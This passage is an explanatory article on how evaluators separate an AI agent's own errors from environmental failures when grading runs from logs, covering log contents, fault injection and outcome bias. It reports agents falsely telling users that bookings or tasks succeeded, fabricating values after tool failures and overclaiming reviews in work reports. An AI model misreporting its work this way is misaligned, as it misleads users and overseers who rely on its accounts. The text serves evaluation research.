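# Telling an autonomous agent's errors from failures of its environment when grading from logs

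## How an autonomous agent's run is recorded and graded

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. It searches, runs programs, fills in forms and sends messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. An agent gets the same "fail" score whether it chose badly, a server it relied on went down, or the test contained a mistake. To find the cause, evaluators read the log, which records the agent's instructions, its actions and the responses to those actions.

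Consider an invented run. A customer wants a flight, and the test software stores six entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Instruction: book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 May, then tell the customer the result |
| 10:02:19 | Agent searches for flights; the search tool returns three, the cheapest at €118 |
| 10:02:31 | Agent sends the €118 flight, the passenger's name and the card details to the booking service |
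| 10:03:01 | Booking service: timeout error, no response after 30 seconds |
| 10:03:06 | Agent's message to the customer: the flight is booked |
| 10:03:07 | End of run; the reservations database holds no booking for this customer |

The run doesn't seem to merit a pass, because the customer has no flight. The agent chose the right flight and sent a correct request, and it could not control the service's failure to answer. But it could have avoided sending a false final message. It could also have looked for the reservation or tried again before writing to anyone.

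### The parts of a test

The *agent* is the system whose decisions the evaluator grades. Here it is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, offers it tools and passes on its tool calls. In a self-driving vehicle, the agent would be the driving system. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on or depends on but does not decide, including the booking service, the database, the customer, the instructions and the machine the agent runs on. The agent decides whether to call the booking service and with what details, but what the service then does is part of the environment.

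The *harness* is the software that sets up the test, runs the agent in it, records the run and has it graded. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "evaluation harness" and uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold. A *grader* scores a run, and may be a program, a second language model or a person. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, as recorded in the log.

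In accident reports, "operator error" means a mistake by the pilot or driver. When an autonomous agent is in control, the agent is the operator, so the term means the agent's own error. The human who supervises the agent is part of the environment.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between questions about the AI system and how it approached the task, and questions about factors outside its control, such as unclear instructions or missing tools. The paper recommends answering the environmental questions first when the aim is to measure capability, because a broken environment distorts the measurement.

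### Grading the final state and grading the steps

The simplest grader for the booking run checks only the final state. It queries the reservations database, finds no row for the customer and returns a fail. Anthropic also uses a flight example to define a run's outcome. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight.

The final state is easy to confuse with the final answer. A grader that read only the agent's closing message would pass the booking run, since the message reads like a finished job. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, four systems scored 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher when graded on the reply alone than under a strict score that also required the right actions and the right resulting state.

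A step grader judges each action in the trajectory in order. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a language model as the step grader. The model receives every thought, tool call and response, checks them against a set procedure, and returns the index of the first wrong step and the type of failure, such as a skipped precondition or a claim that no response supports. In the booking run, such a grader would accept the search and the booking request and place the first error at the 10:03:06 message. The final-state grader fails the whole run without identifying the cause.

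The two methods can also give different pass/fail results for the run. A timeout means only that no answer arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the service may have carried out the action anyway, so an agent that retries without checking whether the first attempt succeeded can book the same seat twice. The run could therefore end in four ways after 10:03:01.

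| What exists | What the agent does | Final-state grade | Step grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No booking | Says the flight is booked | Fail | Fail, at the message |
| No booking | Checks, retries, reports that it could not book | Fail | Pass |
| A booking | Says the flight is booked, without checking | Pass | Fail, at the message |
| A booking | Checks, then says the flight is booked | Pass | Pass |

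When a run is graded only on its final state, an honest agent fails if a service it needs is down, and a careless agent passes if a timeout happens to work in its favor. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, calls the second case a "false-pass" and counts a run as a success only when it passes both the outcome check and the process check.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, and found that 27 to 78 per cent of the passes, depending on the model and domain, broke at least one requirement. They checked whether the agent followed company policy, described the policy correctly, reported data as the tools had returned it, and did what it claimed. Two further checks covered the customer's stated wishes and unanswered questions. GPT-5 made the judgements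 that needed interpretation, so the figures include its mistakes as well as the agents'. The researchers also read 131 cases by hand and found flaws in the benchmark.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test exists to predict later behaviour, and that a success that came from a shortcut or luck may not survive a small change in the surroundings. The paper is replying to the "a win is a win" argument, a reasonable objection to grading steps at all, which holds that customers want flights and do not care how the agent got them. The paper says this confuses a test with the real job. Still, a grader can be wrong about a good run. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking task and "failed" the test as written, though its solution was better for the user. A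 step grader with a rigid procedure can make the same mistake, and is probably more likely to, because it has to judge many steps instead of one outcome.

However, a grader cannot tell from the final state alone who or what was at fault. The final state is the same in the first two rows of the table, but only one of the two agents did anything wrong.

### What the log has to contain

A step's grade depends on the log entries behind it. The six lines of the booking log are enough to suspect that the agent was at fault, but not to prove it. The table lists the entries an investigator would need, each with a question that can't be answered without it.

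| Entry | Question about the booking run |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions shown to the agent | Did anything tell the agent to confirm a reservation before reporting it? |
| Raw tool responses | Did a timeout error reach the agent, or an empty reply marked "ok"? |
| Snapshots of state | Did the request create a booking that later vanished, or none at all? |
| Exit codes | Did the script that sent the request finish, or crash halfway? |
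| Memory and time counters | Was the booking service slow, or was the test machine starved? |
| Software versions | Had the model or the booking tool changed since the last good run? |
| Random seeds | Would the same random draws lead to the same false message? |
| The grader's input and verdict | Did the grader query the database that this run wrote to? |

Kirgis and colleagues note that the text an agent reads comes partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider. The task file alone therefore doesn't contain all of the agent's instructions, so the log has to include the assembled text. In Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the record of each model call includes the full list of messages sent and the tools available, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*.

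The wording of a tool's response can greatly affect whether a model makes things up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model called a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and the tool never returned a usable one. The experiment measured how often the model invented or relayed a value without warning, or blamed a restriction that did not exist. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a typical deployment prompt, the rate was zero when the tool reported a timeout or a server error, but 45.3 per cent when it returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. A log that recorded both cases as "tool call failed" would omit the detail that best predicted the model's behaviour. The rates may not carry over to the invented log, because the experiment tested an older model on lookups rather than on actions such as bookings.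 Even so, they make the agent in that log look odd, and a sensible investigator would first check whether the scaffold had passed on the timeout error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, lists scaffolds that fail silently among the reasons why scores come out too low.

Snapshots of state have to come from more than one moment. A single query at the end of the run cannot distinguish a booking that never existed from one that the service made and then cancelled. (A snapshot good enough to read may still be too incomplete to restart the run from.)

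An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, by convention zero for success. Some programs print nothing whether they succeed or crash, so the exit code is the only record of which happened. If the operating system kills a process for using too much memory, an investigator without a memory counter may also have to infer this from the exit code, because UK AISI's list of limits that can halt a run covers messages, tokens and time but not memory.

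A log should record both a run's total time and its working time. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* distinguishes the two, with working time excluding most waiting, such as on a provider's rate limits or a human's approval. If only total time were recorded, an agent that hit a one-hour limit after forty minutes in a queue would look the same as one that spent the hour repeating the same steps without progress.

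Inspect also stores package versions and the exact revision of the test code, with a flag for uncommitted changes. But no harness can fully establish which version of a remotely hosted model it is calling. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address. They also describe an update to OpenAI's interface that removed one setting for two models and broke several scaffolds at once. A series of failures that began on the day of such an update is weak evidence about the agent.

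Seeds matter because the same agent does not always do the same thing on the same task. Cao and colleagues ran each task in their experiment four times with different seeds. In the retail half, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 92 per cent of tasks and all four times on 58 per cent, so it both passed and failed on about a third of the tasks.

The log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Kirgis and colleagues ask for these because audits of popular benchmarks have found many wrong verdicts, and nobody can review a verdict without seeing what the grader was given.

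Even a good harness does not record everything. Inspect truncates output to 100 lines in its record of commands. By default, it keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so a fault that raises no error can go unrecorded.

### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

The harness recorded every line of the booking log, but the agent wrote the content of the 10:03:06 entry. That entry is good evidence that the agent told the customer about a booking, but poor evidence that the booking existed, because the agent's reliability is in doubt. The timeout entry came from software that the agent does not control.

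The same thing happens in real runs as in the invented one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight reservation without taking the page snapshots it was supposed to take, declared the booking complete, and added both flights to the user's calendar, although nobody had verified that the flights existed.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this happens in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45 per cent of the failed airline runs, the agent's last message claimed an action that was not in the database. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the classification in 91.5 per cent of cases. The share was only 3 per cent in a telecom domain where the simulated customer could inspect the state independently. This fits the idea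 that outside checks suppress false claims, though one domain cannot prove it. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani had to exclude two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. Among the rest, 75.8 per cent of the failed runs with a recorded status were marked "success".

The same gap appears in reading and coding tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs came with a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported fixing a database set-up routine, but the routine discarded every instruction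 it received.

An agent's confident account of its run can also mislead the grader. Advani had five language models read τ²-bench transcripts and separate false successes from true ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. Four of the five did slightly better when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The sample was about 200 runs, but the result suggests that the message misled the judges, since they did no worse with less to read.

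The agent's written reasoning is harder to use. Kirgis and colleagues want it in the log because it often shows an intention before the agent acts on it. *GroundEval* (2026) excludes it from grading and scores only what an outsider can observe, because written reasoning may not match the process that produced the action. Advani's data give some support to excluding it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success, tended to reason about why the request should have worked and did not check whether it had. Graders can fairly use the reasoning as a clue to what the agent had noticed by a certain moment. For example, if the reasoning at 10:03:04 mentions the timeout, the agent had noticed it by then.

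One weakness of harness records is that the company under scrutiny often runs the harness. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such records to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, unlike a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks companies that deploy agents to protect their logs against tampering. The hardware proposal goes further by using a chip that the company did not build to verify the machine that wrote the log. This would establish where a log came from, but it would not restore a tool response that the harness had cut off at line 100.

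## Agent error, environmental failure and the cases in between

An *agent error* is an action that was wrong given what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it acted. Sending a message and stopping both count as actions. An *environmental failure* is a fault or event outside the agent's decisions that lowers its chance of success, such as an outage, a corrupt file or an ambiguous instruction.

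The words "could have found out" make the agent responsible for checks it skipped, but not for facts it had no means of learning. The words "outside the agent's decisions" exclude problems the agent caused, even when the error message comes from a server. Neither definition depends on whether the run succeeded. A run can contain both an agent error and an environmental failure, or neither, as when a sensible guess turns out wrong.

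### Four questions

An evaluator can apply the definitions by asking four questions about each event that went wrong.

1. Origin: did the event arise independently of the agent's actions?
2. Detection: could the agent have detected it from the information it had received?
3. Avoidance: could the agent have avoided the event, or avoided acting on it?
4. Recovery: could the agent have recovered afterwards?

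If the event arose independently of the agent, the log contains an environmental failure. It also contains an agent error if the agent could have detected the problem and had a better action available, either before or after the damage. If the agent caused the event, there is no environmental failure, but the agent is at fault only if it could have foreseen the result.

Recovery has to include more than finishing the task, because finishing is sometimes impossible. The agent can nearly always tell the user what happened, so recovery requires at least a truthful report. The benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) expects an agent to retry after a temporary fault and to switch tools after a permanent one. If no other tool can do the job, a graceful stop counts as success.

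Detection is often the hardest question to answer from a log, because the investigator reads the whole transcript, while the agent had seen only part of it when it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that returns "status: success" without changing the reservation. One agent checks the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed, and another checks it only afterwards. Both may send the same false message, but only the first had evidence that it was false when sending it.

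He and colleagues therefore check whether valid contrary evidence had fully reached the agent before it first used the disputed fact. To be valid, the evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same record and state, and be independent of the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the false claim, given what the agent already knew about the task and tools. They ran 1,191 trials with planted faults. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence came before first use in only 17. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for contrary evidence would have wrongly blamed the agent in the other 27 for ignoring evidence it hadn't yet seen.

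Those 27 may still be to blame. He and colleagues used only faults that an ordinary lookup could expose in time, so the agents could have found out. But failing to look is less serious than ignoring evidence, since no agent can verify everything. How much blame it deserves depends on how easy the check was and how much harm a wrong value could do.

### Six log excerpts

Consider six invented excerpts, starting with a service that returns an error.

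```
09:14:02  Agent requests invoice 4471
09:14:02  Service: error 503, temporarily unavailable
09:14:05  Agent's message: the invoice system is down
09:14:05  End of run
```

The agent neither caused the outage nor could have prevented it, so the outage is an environmental failure. Giving up after one call is an agent error, but a small one, because the agent reported the result honestly. The error message described the fault as temporary, and requesting an invoice a second time takes almost no effort. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, replayed agents' runs with faults added to the tool responses. For the weakest of their five agents, adding retries raised success after timeouts from as little as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. A "permission denied" message would change the verdict on giving up, since repeating the same request would probably achieve nothing.

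In the next excerpt, the price tool returns last week's price.

```
11:20:40  Agent requests the price of part A7
11:20:41  Price tool: status ok, 41.00 euros
11:20:55  Agent orders 600 units
11:21:10  Supplier's invoice: 58.00 euros per unit
```

The stale price is an environmental failure. Whether the agent also made an error depends on details missing from these four lines. If the tool's reply included a date, or an earlier entry gave a different price, the agent could have detected the problem. If the agent could have requested a live quotation with one call, an order of 600 units was probably large enough to justify it. If none of these conditions held, the agent did nothing wrong.

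Agents are much worse at noticing a plausible wrong value than an explicit error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and broke one tool call in each faulted trial. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, and a plausible wrong value in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had worked. The agents may have been able to notice more faults than they did, since some of the wrong values contradicted the task itself, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Other wrong values may have contradicted nothing the agent had seen, so a missed fault is not necessarily the agent's error.

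Better prompting can show that an agent could have avoided some of its misses. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks with working tools, but only 5.75 per cent when a tool returned a single well-formed but wrong value. A "failure-aware" prompt raised the second figure to 27.75 per cent. The prompt did not repair the tool's output, so the agent must have been able to handle at least some of those faults. Other attempts were less successful. Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, and detection didn't improve. Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent succeeded in only three or four of ten stale-data cases, whichever remedy they tried.

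The third excerpt ends with an error from the machine.

```
14:02:10  Agent saves a 38 GB copy of the dataset
14:02:11  Storage tool: saved, 4 GB free
14:06:31  Agent starts saving a second copy
14:07:02  Write fails: no space left on device
```

The agent filled the disk after the storage tool reported that 4 GB remained, so this is an agent error, though an evaluator who read only the last line of the log might blame the machine. It would not be an agent error if another program had filled the disk, or if the harness had started the run on a disk still full of an earlier run's files. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only if the log shows which process used the space. Containers killed for lack of memory present the same difficulty.

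The fourth excerpt begins with an ambiguous instruction.

```
16:30:00  Instruction: move my Friday meeting to Monday
16:30:08  Calendar: two meetings on Friday, 10:00 and 15:00
16:30:15  Agent moves the 10:00 meeting
16:30:16  Agent's message: your meeting is now on Monday
```

The instruction, including its ambiguity, is part of the environment. But the agent could detect the ambiguity once the calendar returned two meetings, and it could have asked which one the user meant. If the test provides nobody to answer, the agent has to pick one, but it can still say which one it picked and mention the other. This agent neither asked nor reported its choice, so the user may not learn of the mistake until Monday.

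Sometimes the ambiguity only appears later, for instance if the calendar had shown one meeting but the user had meant the following Friday. Microsoft's guidance for diagnosing failed agent tests recommends marking a case "unclassified" when reasonable people disagree about the right answer. This seems better than forcing a verdict that a second evaluator would reverse.

In the fifth excerpt, a CAPTCHA blocks a correct action.

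```
18:11:20  Agent submits the completed visa form
18:11:21  Website: CAPTCHA, confirm that you are human
18:11:40  Agent's message: the form is ready, please solve
          the CAPTCHA to send it
```

The agent made no error, even though the form never went through. It could not avoid the CAPTCHA, and it passed the remaining step to someone who could complete it. A CAPTCHA exists to keep software out, so the agent's duty to recover doesn't include getting around it. If the agent had triggered the CAPTCHA by sending a hundred requests a minute, its own behaviour would have caused the block.

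It is less clear how far an agent may go to get past other barriers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, locked files that agents needed, and in one arm of the experiment let the agents change the permissions themselves. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct results rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. Changing permissions is a repair in a sandbox, but on a company's server the same command might override a deliberate restriction. An evaluator could judge it only by knowing what the agent was allowed to do.

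Safety filters are also hard to classify. A website's filter belongs to the environment, and a model's own refusal is a decision by the agent. A separate filter run by the model's provider could count as either. The documentation of Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing agents, describes a test setting that cancels the call to the model and inserts a standard refusal instead. In the transcript this looks like a refusal by the agent, so the log has to record whether the model ran.

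The last excerpt involves a request for which the agent has no tool.

```
20:45:03  Instruction: has my refund arrived?
20:45:03  Tools available: search_orders, update_address
20:45:12  Agent's message: your refund of 64 euros arrived
          on Tuesday
```

The missing tool is an environmental failure, but the invented refund is an agent error, because the agent had the list of tools from the start and could have said that it had no way to check. Kraishan's results support treating the two separately. When a tool became unavailable during a task, agents noticed in 91.2 per cent of trials, about as often as they noticed the other explicit errors. But they reached the same end state as a fault-free run in only 39.9 per cent of trials, while two fault-free runs agreed in 63.3 per cent. Agents that noticed the loss still lacked the tool, so some of the failures probably involved no agent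 error.

### Two faults in one event

In the booking run, the timeout was an environmental failure and the false message that followed was an agent error. An evaluator who must choose one label for the run will either excuse the message or blame the agent for the timeout. It is better to record two findings, each with its own log entry.

Kaynar and colleagues' experiment shows why the second finding deserves its own score. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and planted nine types of fault. They then classified the final answers as correct, fabricated or honest failures, such as a statement that the data was unavailable. Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6 per cent ended correctly, 17.3 per cent in fabrication and 37.1 per cent in honest failure. When the agents met a locked file that they could not unlock, only 6.6 per cent of runs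 ended correctly. A pass/fail score would group together the 78.1 per cent that ended in honest failure and the 15.3 per cent that ended in fabrication, even though the agents could have reported the problem instead of fabricating an answer.

The agents also behaved differently under the same planned faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 against 67.6 per cent) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0 against 5.5 per cent). When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The tools were no worse in those runs, so the extra fabrications came from the agents.

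Kaynar and colleagues' label "fabricated" covers more than agent error. In one case, a faulty tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up to 32,000 dollars when the true total was 48,750. They count this as a fabrication because they compare the answer with the truth. By the four questions, the agent was at fault only if it could have noticed that rows were missing. The difference affects a large share of the results, since faults of this type had the highest fabrication rate, at 38.3 per cent.

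Guidance written for repairing agents can also blur the distinction between agent error and environmental failure. Microsoft advises checking first that the services were healthy during the run, then that the test was sound, and only then diagnosing the agent. Where an agent called a tool correctly and the tool failed, the advice is "Fix the tool, not the agent." This order is reasonable for repairs, but the same guidance attributes an answer made up without any source to the accessibility of the source. Making the source easier to reach may well prevent more made-up answers, but an evaluator grading the run still has to count this one as the agent's error.

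### What happens when only the environment changes

Changing the environment while keeping the agent the same can show how much the environment contributes to failures. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aegis* with five benchmarks, covering airline service, retail, file systems, customer records and medical records. They drew 50 tasks from each, used 30 to study failures and held back 20 to test their remedies. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3.

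Their taxonomy comes from 142 failed runs with 3,656 turns between agent and environment. They divided each task into subtasks, roughly one per tool call, and split calls that contained two decisions. For example, they split changing a reservation into judging whether the airline's rules allowed the change and then making it. In each failed run, they marked the first subtask that went wrong and stayed wrong. These failures fell into six categories.

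| Category | What went wrong | Change to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| State-space navigation | The agent did not find all the data it needed | Tools reveal what lies nearby, such as the number of records still unread |
| State awareness | The agent was mistaken about where it was, for example in which folder | Tools confirm the new position after every move |
| Tool output processing | The agent compared, sorted or calculated wrongly | Tools return results already sorted or calculated |
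| Domain rule violation | The agent broke a rule, or wrongly believed that a rule forbade a valid action | Tools reject forbidden actions and mark permitted ones |
| User instruction following | The agent did not do what the user had asked | None |
| Resource exhaustion | The agent ran out of turns or tokens | Tools carry out the likely next call in advance |

The average rise in success ranged from 6.7 to 12.5 per cent across the five benchmarks. The paper writes "per cent", but its failure counts fit percentage points. The gain was 11.8 on the tasks that Song and colleagues had studied and 7.0 on the held-back tasks. The lower figure is the better guide because they designed the changes around failures in the tasks they had studied, though it rests on only 20 tasks per benchmark. A smaller model, xLAM-2 8B, gained 8.8 on the held-back tasks.

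Most of the six categories describe mistakes by the agent, so these gains do not mean that the environment was at fault in the original failures. An agent that has every handling time and miscalculates the average has made an error, even if a tool that supplies the average would have prevented it. Song and colleagues found that the models could do such calculations reliably when given only the relevant figures, and they attribute the errors to distraction by the rest of the transcript. The medical failures are closer to environmental ones, because a tool returned partial patient records by default and the agent was often unaware of this. When the tool's output included the number of records remaining, GPT-4.1's navigation failures on the 30 studied tasks fell from ten to none, though four runs then exhausted their limits.

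The method marks only the first failure in each run, so it can't record an outage followed by a false report as two faults. It also leaves out most outages and crashes, which AgentRx's failure categories treat differently. It is mainly useful for showing how much a better-designed environment can reduce agent error.

Later evidence points in the same direction. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) told agents that had failed a task what was wrong with their tools, and accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points across five models. Their experiment differed from Song and colleagues' in that the tools were deliberately broken and the hint came only after a failure.

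### Fault injection and the duty to recover

Fault injection means breaking a tool on purpose to see what the agent does. In Strands Agents, a plug-in between the agent and its tools can cancel a call and return a timeout or network error. It can also let the call go through and then shorten, delete or garble parts of the response. The documentation recommends also running every case without a fault for comparison. Strands offers separate scores for how clearly the agent reported the failure, how much of the goal it achieved and how sensibly it tried to recover. An agent that scores well on reporting and badly on completion may have had no way around the fault.

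Some benchmarks rely on faults that occur naturally. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks against live servers with real rate limits. Such faults are realistic, but the evaluator has to work out afterwards what happened, whereas with an injected fault the evaluator knows its type and location in advance. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) goes further by using simulated tools with fixed seeds, so an evaluator can repeat each episode exactly.

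A fault-injection test breaks a tool on purpose to see how the agent responds, so the broken tool alone does not excuse a failed run, as it might in an ordinary test. This standard is fair only if the agent had some acceptable way to respond, and the designers have to establish that before they run any agent.

Tian and colleagues' benchmark, ToolBench-X, takes this requirement seriously. It contains 1,106 multi-step tasks with five types of fault:

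- The tool's documentation no longer matches its behaviour.
- The agent's request gets lost or altered on the way to the tool.
- The tool crashes or times out.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources disagree or are incomplete.

Every task keeps at least one route to the correct answer, such as a retry, a substitute tool or a cross-check. A program ran the expected recovery route for each candidate task, and five reviewers spent 800 hours checking the tasks. They removed 144 of the 1,250 candidates.

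The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0 per cent. Models did best with unexpected formats, averaging 58.1 per cent, and worst with requests that were lost or altered. To separate the effect of the faults from the difficulty of the tasks, Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with working tools. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher.

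Most of that loss seems to come from poor diagnosis. The hints about what was wrong recovered about 60 to 80 per cent of it. Giving the agents ten more rounds without a hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so lack of time was not the main problem. Persistence didn't reliably help either. After the first failed call, every model most often tried the same tool again, whatever its overall score. Newer models may do better.

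ToolBench-X checks that a recovery route works, but not always that the agent could have known to take it. When two sources conflict, the benchmark treats the original answer as correct, and a hint may give the agent information that it had no other way of obtaining. He and colleagues' method fills this gap by requiring a legitimate way for contrary evidence to reach the agent before it uses the false fact. To call a failure in such a test an agent error, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent could have both detected the problem and recovered from it.

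The fault must also have reached the agent. In Kraishan's experiment, agents sometimes never called the tool that was set to fail, and Kraishan excluded those trials. Kaynar and colleagues kept 118 such runs among their 2,100. They also kept 84 runs in which the fault fired but changed nothing, because the response was too short to cut or had nothing to distort. Because the agent met no actual fault in these runs, the published rates describe the planned experiment better than how agents respond to a fault.

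### Who decides where the boundary lies

The main objection to this distinction is that the boundary between agent and environment depends on what the evaluator decided to measure. For example, *Same Error, Different Recovery* notes that the client, meaning the software that calls the tool, currently handles recovery. A gateway between agent and tools could in principle retry failed calls instead. The 503 error in the invoice example would then never reach the agent, and there would be no agent error to find, even though the model would be no better. Song and colleagues made a similar change when they moved the airline's rule checks into its tools.

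Benchmarks also differ in what they require of an agent. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) classifies the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 as its tools change between versions of a test. It attributes about 20 to 25 per cent of them to "infeasible expectation", which it treats as a limit of the benchmark, not a failure of the agent. An evaluator testing whether the agent recognises impossible requests might score some of the same runs as agent errors.

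The objection is right that no log contains the boundary. It doesn't follow that every boundary is equally good, or that an evaluator may draw it after seeing the results. A company that reads its own agent's failures first will be tempted to class the embarrassing ones as environmental, and a competitor will be tempted to do the reverse. Evaluators should therefore state the boundary before anyone reads the runs. The statement needs to cover at least these points:

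- which components count as the agent, including any retry logic and safety filters
- which faults are part of the test
- what information and tools the agent will have
- how much checking and retrying the task requires
- which ways around an obstacle the agent may not use
- what happens to cases that fit no category

Phrasing the categories so that graders can agree on them also helps. When Kraishan first sorted agents' reactions to faults into three groups, agreement between a model and a human grader was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when the only question was whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agreement between two model graders was 0.58 when they sorted runs by type of behaviour and 0.91 when they compared final answers with the truth. But the easier question is sometimes the wrong one.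 In the case of the half-read table, comparing the answer with the truth cannot show whether the agent could have noticed the missing rows.

Two evaluators can still draw the boundary between agent error and environmental failure differently, and so reach different scores from the same logs. But if both state their boundaries in advance, readers can see that the scores measure different things and choose the one that suits their purpose.

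## Whether a grade should leave out what the agent could not control

Finding an environmental failure in a log does not settle what it should do to the agent's grade. An evaluator could count the failed run against the agent anyway, or adjust the grade so that the failure makes no difference. The argument for adjusting has three steps:

1. A grade should measure how good the agent's decisions were.
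2. The outcome of a run depends on those decisions and also on outside events.
3. A grade based on the outcome therefore changes when outside events change, even if the decisions stay the same. To measure the decisions, the evaluator has to remove the effect of those events.

It is hard to dispute that outcomes depend on both the agent's decisions and its environment, as the four possible endings of the booking run showed. Whether a grade should measure decisions depends on what grades are for, and people who care only about results reject the idea. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "remove the effect" could mean ignoring the outage or taking account of it.

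### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. It can lead graders to count the outcome even when the grade is supposed to exclude it. The classic evidence is a set of five experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988).

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that there were warning signs. Baron and Hershey therefore gave their subjects all the relevant information the decision maker had, so that the outcome could add no evidence about the quality of the decision.

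In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases the gap was 0.70 points, even though many students remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

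Subjects might have suspected that the physician knew more than the text mentioned, so another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. Subjects rated, on a scale from −30 to 30, the decision to take an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200. The average rating was 7.5 when the bet won and −6.5 when it lost. They also gave lower ratings for choosing the safe option if the risky one would have paid off.

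One of the experiments resembles the choice of whether to trust an agent with more work. In it, another student chose twice between a deck of cards that was half red and a deck with an unknown mix, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the subject. Subjects then decided whether to let the student choose for them again. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggested the unknown deck had more red cards than black. But after two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

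Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision received a rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. In the original experiment the differences were 0.53 and 0.21, but the students saw both outcomes, so the figures are not directly comparable. Neither experiment had a group that saw no outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

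*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes almost the same question. The averages were 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. The stated risk of death also varied, between 8 and 2 per cent, so this comparison isolates the effect of the outcome less well than the other two.

Only 44 of the people in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successes 0.64 standard deviations higher. An evaluation team should probably expect its human graders to think outcomes are relevant, and should not rely on telling them to ignore outcomes.

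### Hindsight bias

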